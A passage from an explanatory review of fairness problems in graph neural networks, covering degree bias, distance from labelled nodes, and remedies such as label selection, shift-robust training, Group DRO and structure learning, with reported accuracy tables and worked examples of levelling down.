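Subramonian and colleagues name four groups that degree bias could marginalise. Their experiments measured the loss on nodes with few links and did not directly measure harm to those groups.

| Group named | What the experiments found | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of less-cited papers | Generally higher loss on papers with few links | That the authors receive less recognition |
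| Junior researchers | Generally higher loss on researchers with few co-authors | That these researchers are junior, or that others overlook them as collaborators |
| Makers of new or niche products | Generally higher loss on products with few links | That these products are new or niche, or that their makers lose sales |
| Authors of short or standalone websites | No degree bias on the two Wikipedia networks | The whole claim |

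Even in citation networks, low degree only loosely identifies less-cited papers, because the analysis ignores the direction of links. A paper's degree counts both the papers it cites and the papers that cite it, so a frequently cited paper with a short reference list can have the same degree as a rarely cited one with a long list.

The social harm also depends on what the predictions are used for. Subramonian and colleagues warn that reducing degree bias in a system built for surveillance would further invade the privacy of people with few links. A model's poor accuracy may protect those people.

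## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

A remedy can narrow an accuracy gap by improving predictions for the worse-off subgroup or by worsening them for the better-off one. Moral philosophers call the second levelling down. Suppose a model correctly predicts 90 per cent of the near half of the test nodes and 60 per cent of the far half. A remedy that lowers accuracy on the near half to 80 per cent and leaves the far half unchanged cuts the gap from 30 points to 20 without improving accuracy for either half.

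Papers usually report average accuracy and some measure of the gap, but not the accuracy of the worst subgroup. With two subgroups, arithmetic recovers it:

worse subgroup's accuracy = average accuracy − s × gap

Here s is the better subgroup's share of the nodes. In the example, the worse subgroup's accuracy is 75 − 0.5 × 30 = 60 before the remedy and 70 − 0.5 × 20 = 60 after it. If the gap narrows and the average doesn't fall, the worse subgroup must have gained. If the average falls, the worse subgroup gains only when the fall is smaller than s times the reduction in the gap.

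### Choosing which nodes to label

A node's distance from the training set depends on which nodes are labelled, so the most direct remedy is to change which ones are. In the five-node path, with only node 1 labelled and one round of averaging, node 4 is 6 away from the training set. Labelling node 5 as well cuts this to 3. For the subgroup of nodes 3 and 4, the distance term in the theorem of Ma, Deng and Mei falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Labelling node 2 instead of node 5 would change nothing, because its aggregated feature is the same as node 1's.

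Su and Wu choose which nodes to label using only the links, so they can do it before collecting labels or checking features. They look for a set of a given size that keeps the greatest distance from any node to its nearest chosen node as small as possible. Finding the best set is too slow on large networks, so they use farthest-first traversal, a shortcut that repeatedly adds the node farthest from those already chosen. Starting from node 1, the shortcut adds node 5, which leaves node 3 two links from a labelled node. Labelling nodes 1 and 4 would have left no node more than one link away. The shortcut's greatest distance is never more than twice the best possible.

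They labelled 0.5 per cent of each network and measured the gap between the best and worst groups at one to five links from the labelled nodes. For a GCN, accuracy in per cent and the gap in points were:

| Network | Random labels | Sampling by PageRank | Farthest-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 37.08, gap 13.23 | 47.87, gap 9.52 | 49.03, gap 8.23 |
| Citeseer | 36.35, gap 10.23 | 42.27, gap 8.25 | 50.98, gap 7.32 |
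| CoraFull | 8.13, gap 3.23 | 12.48, gap 2.10 | 15.25, gap 1.23 |
| Coauthor CS | 57.75, gap 16.23 | 55.50, gap 15.23 | 61.75, gap 14.32 |

Farthest-first labelling narrows the gap without levelling down. On Cora, it gives an average accuracy of 49.03 per cent and a gap of 8.23 points, so the worst group must score at least 40.80 per cent. Under random labelling, the worst group cannot score more than the average of 37.08 per cent. The same reasoning shows a gain for the worst group in seven of the eight combinations of GCN or GraphSAGE with these networks, all except GCN on Coauthor CS. This assumes that nodes more than five links away, which count towards accuracy but not towards the gap, make little difference. Some individual nodes may still have lost accuracy, because the worst group contains different nodes under each labelling.

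Ma, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Partition-Based Active Learning for Graph Neural Networks*, use the features as well. Two of them, Jiaqi Ma and Qiaozhu Mei, also wrote the 2021 paper, and the new method, GraphPart, follows from a similar bound that applies to one node at a time. The expected error of node i is at most

cKεᵢ + the margin loss of the closest labelled node in the same part of the network

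where εᵢ is the distance between the two nodes' aggregated features, and the threshold of the margin loss also rises with εᵢ. Labels need to change gradually only within each part, so two communities can have quite different labels even if their features are similar.

GraphPart starts with every node as its own community and repeatedly merges the pair that most increases the number of links inside communities compared with chance. It stops merging at a number of communities chosen without labels, which is 7 for Cora and 14 for Citeseer. It then gives each of these parts the same number of labels. Within each part, it clusters the nodes by aggregated features and labels the node closest to the centre of each cluster. A variant, GraphPartFar, also avoids nodes that resemble those already chosen in other parts.

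With 20 labels in total, a GCN reached these macro-F1 scores, out of 100:

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 49.7 | 37.6 | 55.7 |
| FeatProp | 71.0 | 42.9 | 65.4 |
| GraphPart | 76.1 | 45.4 | 73.2 |
| GraphPartFar | 68.6 | 55.2 | 67.5 |

FeatProp clusters the whole network without dividing it first. The differences between methods shrink as labels accumulate. On Cora with 80 labels, random choice scored 71.6, FeatProp 79.9 and GraphPart 80.3. Choosing the nodes with the most neighbours can be much worse than choosing at random. On Physics, a network of researchers, this method scored 13.4 with 10, 20 or 40 labels, about the score of a model that puts everyone in one class that covers half the network. Random choice scored between 65.6 and 82.5.

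The 2022 paper measured the gap by sorting test nodes into ten groups according to how far their aggregated features were from those of 40 labelled nodes (320 on CoraFull). Accuracy still fell with distance when GraphPart selected the nodes to label, but on most networks the gap was narrower than with random selection. Average scores also mostly rose, so the groups farther from the labelled nodes probably improved.

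GraphPart minimises the total distance, whereas farthest-first traversal tries to keep the greatest distance small, and these aims can conflict. Suppose one more label could bring either 90 nodes closer by 1 unit each or five remote nodes closer by 10 units each. The first option reduces the total by 90 and the second by 50, so a method that minimises the total would neglect the remote nodes. Giving every part the same number of labels offsets this if the remote nodes form their own community.

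Neither method needs to know the subgroups in advance, and both address covariate shift. They do little about concept shift, because when a homophilic node and a heterophilic node of another class have the same aggregated features, labeling the first makes the second look well covered. Ma, Ma and colleagues also warn that the effect of their selection on other fairness measures, such as equal opportunity, needs separate study.

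An organisation can't always choose which cases it has labels for. A lender, for example, sees repayment only from people it has lent to. *Shift-Robust GNNs* (Zhu, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of spam detection, where fewer than one account in a hundred may be abusive. Random labelling would find hardly any abusers, so analysts seek them out and end up with an unrepresentative training set.

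### Correcting for an unrepresentative training set

Zhu and colleagues leave the labels as they are and change the training. They draw a random sample of unlabelled nodes to represent the whole network, then try to make the labelled nodes resemble it. Their loss is

(1/M) Σ βᵢ ℓᵢ + λ d(labelled nodes, random sample)

where M is the number of labelled nodes, ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss on labelled node i and βᵢ is that node's weight.

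The penalty d measures how much the GNN's features differ between the two sets. It adds up the difference in their averages, the difference in their spread, and three further differences in the shape of their distributions. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce these differences, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to fitting the labels.

The weights βᵢ are for models such as SGC and APPNP, whose averaging step has no trainable parameters. Suppose three labelled nodes have a feature value of 0 and one has a value of 6, while the random sample averages 3. Giving the node at 6 a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of ⅔ raises the labelled average from 1.5 to 3. If all four were at 0, no weights could raise the average, so reweighting can't help a subgroup that no labelled node resembles.

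To test the method, they built clustered training sets by picking random nodes and adding nearby nodes of the same class. Across 100 such sets, a GCN's score fell as the labelled nodes became less like the rest of the network. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Model and training set | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, random | 80.8 | 70.3 | 79.8 |
| GCN, clustered | 67.6 | 62.7 | 60.6 |
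| GCN with the penalty, clustered | 69.6 | 64.7 | 67.0 |
| APPNP, clustered | 71.3 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| APPNP with penalty and weights, clustered | 73.5 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their method removes at least 40 per cent of the damage. That figure compares the full method, built on APPNP, with a plain GCN, so it includes the benefit of switching models. On Cora, the switch to APPNP alone accounts for 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained. Adding the penalty to the GCN removed 15 per cent of the damage on Cora, 26 per cent on Citeseer and 33 per cent on Pubmed.

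These are averages over all test nodes, with no breakdown by subgroup. Most of the network lies outside the labelled clusters, so a higher average probably means better predictions for far nodes, but the paper doesn't test this.

The method also compares the labelled nodes with the whole network, not with any subgroup. After a random split, the labelled nodes differ from the whole network only by chance, so the method has little to correct, even though some nodes are still far from the training set. Han and colleagues tested the method on random splits. On Citeseer with five labels per class, it reached 64.84 per cent accuracy, against 61.27 for a GCN. With 20 labels per class, it was slightly worse than a GCN on all three citation networks. On OGBN-Arxiv, it scored 68.01 per cent, against 71.91 for a GCN.

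Zhu and colleagues assume that nodes with the same computed features have the same label probabilities in training and test, so their method addresses only covariate shift. Most of the accuracy loss remained with their method on the majority-to-minority split described earlier, where concept shift is the main problem.

### Training for the worst-off subgroup

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small subgroup counts for little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

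min over f of [ max over λ of Σ λ_g L_g(f) ]

L_g(f) is the average loss of model f on group g, and the weights λ_g are non-negative and sum to 1. If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, equal weights give a weighted loss of 0.4, while putting all the weight on the second group gives the maximum, 0.6. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), a paper on training with incomplete medical tests, explains that the maximum always comes from putting all the weight on a single group, so the method minimises the loss of the worst-performing group.

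The method can be expensive under concept shift. In the earlier two-class example, 80 per cent of nodes are homophilic, and an aggregated feature of 2.4 usually means class A for a homophilic node and class B for a heterophilic one. Suppose a model sees only that feature:

| Rule at 2.4 | Accuracy on homophilic nodes | Accuracy on heterophilic nodes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict A | 83% | 17% | 70% |
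| Predict A or B at random, equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Ordinary training leads to the rule that always predicts A. Group DRO leads to the random rule, because that is the best available rule for the worse-off group, the heterophilic nodes. Their accuracy rises by 33 points, while average accuracy falls by 20. The average falls less if the model is also given each node's own features.

Ness and colleagues retrained their models with a form of Group DRO loss, using ranges of local homophily as the groups. They also favoured the rare range by using its score on validation nodes to decide which version of each model to keep.

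Group DRO has a more basic problem with groups defined by distance from the training set. Every labelled node is at distance zero, so the far subgroup has no labelled nodes and therefore no loss to minimise. Researchers could hide some of the labels, treat the hidden nodes farthest from the remaining labelled ones as a group, and train on that group's loss, but this would use up labels that are already scarce. The method is better suited to groups that have labelled members, such as those defined by degree, gender or race.

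Some methods don't need group labels. *Distributionally Robust Semi-Supervised Learning Over Graphs* (Sadeghi, Ma and colleagues, 2021) minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data. This protects against noisy or slightly altered features. It can protect a subgroup far from the training data only if the distance is large enough to include it, and a large distance also means training for many distributions that never occur.

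According to *Grad2Fair*, researchers have tested worst-group methods that don't use group labels mainly on tabular data, and their effectiveness on networks is largely unexplored. Grad2Fair trains a model in two stages. The first deliberately strengthens the model's biases by encouraging it to rely on shortcuts. The second uses gradients, which measure how strongly each node's loss pushes the model to change, to give hard nodes more weight. The method relies on misclassified nodes from different demographic groups having different gradients. They did on German, a network of credit applicants, but on the Pokec-z social network the two groups' gradients overlapped completely. The method targets the parity measures, so the results don't settle whether predictions for the worst-off group become more accurate.

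### Changing the links

Han and colleagues keep the training set and change how information spreads from it. Their method, called label position unbiased structure learning (LPSL), replaces the averaging matrix of a GNN with a new matrix B, in which each entry is the weight that one node gives to another. B solves this problem:

minimise ‖I − B‖² + λ tr(BᵀL̃B), subject to BT1 = c1

The first term keeps B close to the identity matrix I, so each node relies mainly on its own features. The second term, where L̃ = I − Ã, is small when linked nodes give similar weights to the rest of the network, which keeps B close to the original links. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the constraint, the solution is a constant multiple of P, the matrix used to compute the label proximity score. The constraint gives every node the same label proximity score, c.

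In the five-node path with node 1 labelled, the scores fell from 0.44 for node 2 to 0.01 for node 5. Under the constraint, nodes 2 to 5 all give node 1 the same weight. If node 5 is also labelled, only the sum of the two weights has to be the same across nodes, so node 2 can still draw mostly on node 1 and node 4 mostly on node 5.

An exact solution would give almost every pair of nodes a nonzero weight, so LPSL adds a term that pushes small weights to zero. It then alternates between adjusting B and raising a penalty on nodes whose score differs from c. The constraint depends on which nodes have labels, so LPSL has to solve the problem again whenever the training set changes.

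The method raised average accuracy most when labels were scarce. On Cora, a GCN improved from 70.68 to 76.58 per cent with five labels per class, but only from 88.60 to 88.75 with 60 per cent of nodes labelled. Accuracy fell in two cases, from 88.48 to 87.75 per cent for a GCN on Pubmed with 60 per cent of nodes labelled, and from 71.61 to 69.20 for APPNP on OGBN-Arxiv.

Han and colleagues also compared LPSL with GRADE, an earlier method for reducing degree bias that trains on copies of the network altered in a fixed pattern. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across groups of test nodes, in percentage points. The average accuracy, in per cent, is that standard deviation divided by the ratio of standard deviation to average accuracy, which they also report.

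| Network and model | Average accuracy | Spread by label proximity | Spread by degree | Spread by shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 81.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Cora, GRADE | 79.5 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Cora, GCN with LPSL | 84.6 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 71.8 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Citeseer, GRADE | 71.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Citeseer, GCN with LPSL | 72.7 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

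With two groups of equal size, the spread would be half the gap, and the worse group's accuracy would be the average minus the spread. On Cora, grouped by label proximity, the worse group's accuracy would then be about 75.3 per cent for the GCN, 74.6 for GRADE and 80.2 for LPSL. These estimates are rough because the real tests had more groups, but they suggest that GRADE's more even results on Cora come partly from levelling down, while LPSL raises the accuracy of the worse-off groups. On Citeseer, GRADE reduced the spread by degree but increased the spread by label proximity, so a method that narrows one gap can widen another.

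LPSL needs the positions of the labelled nodes but doesn't need the subgroups to be defined in advance. It equalises how much information nodes receive from the labelled nodes, regardless of whether that information is right. More influence from labelled nodes could lead to wrong predictions in a network where neighbours usually belong to different classes, and Han and colleagues mainly studied homophilic networks, where neighbours tend to share a class.

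*Normalize Then Propagate* mentions two other ways to reach distant nodes. One adds links between labelled nodes and remote ones, and the other repeatedly retrains the model on its own predictions for unlabelled nodes. Both require more computation. Retraining can also reinforce the model's mistakes, which, according to the theory of Ma, Deng and Mei, are most likely on nodes far from the training set.

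### Designs against degree bias

Other remedies change the model so that it does better on nodes with few neighbours. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) describes two early designs. Tang and colleagues gave the averaging step parameters that depend on a node's degree and added a second network that learns how the parameters for different degrees relate. Tail-GNN learns from high-degree nodes what information a low-degree node is missing and supplies it. More recently, *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* proposed training a model to give similar representations to nodes of the same class and different ones to nodes of other classes, with each pair weighted according to how hard it is to learn.

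Subramonian and colleagues derive four aims for such remedies from their theory:

- Make the neighbourhoods of low-degree nodes more diverse, for example by adding links.
- Give low-degree and high-degree nodes a similar density of labelled nodes around them.
- Reduce the differences between the two groups' representations, in both average and spread.
- Reduce the difference in how fast the model learns from each group.

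Their own formula shows that adding links is risky. In the one-layer example, giving a node with one neighbour of its own class a second such neighbour lowers the upper limit on its chance of misclassification from 0.33 to 0.27, but a second neighbour of the other class raises it to 0.60. Adding links therefore requires a good guess at the classes of both nodes, and such guesses are least accurate for the nodes that need help.

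Evening out label density is a form of label selection that connects degree bias with distance from the training set. In the same example, a labelled neighbour helped a node with one neighbour much more than a node with ten.

Making representations more alike can narrow the gap by making the better-off group worse off. There was no degree bias on the Chameleon and Squirrel datasets because high-degree nodes don't benefit from having many neighbours of mixed classes. Subramonian and colleagues note that a change in homophily between training and test can reduce degree bias in the same way, while lowering overall performance. They don't test a remedy built on the four aims.

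Newer models still lose accuracy on low-degree nodes. Guo and colleagues trained twelve methods on the high-degree nodes of six networks and tested them on the low-degree ones. GraphMAE, which trains by reconstructing hidden features, had the smallest drop, averaging 6.75 points across the networks. The newer pretrained graph models did no better, and embeddings that use only the links had the largest drops.

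None of these degree-based designs directly addresses concept shift, which requires a model to treat nodes with different patterns differently. Ness and colleagues describe two designs that do. Mowst sends each node either to a predictor that uses only its features or to one that also uses the links, and Node-MoE selects each node's averaging method from several options. Neither needs someone to specify the subgroups, but the model has to infer each node's pattern from unlabelled data.

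In tests on five networks, models designed for heterophilic networks tended to have slightly smaller gaps than GCN and GraphSAGE on the two homophilic networks, but not on the three heterophilic ones. An MLP, which ignores links, did better than all six GNNs on the rare heterophilic nodes of both homophilic networks. Ignoring links is the simplest way to improve accuracy on those nodes, but a model that does so for every node loses the accuracy that links add for the majority.
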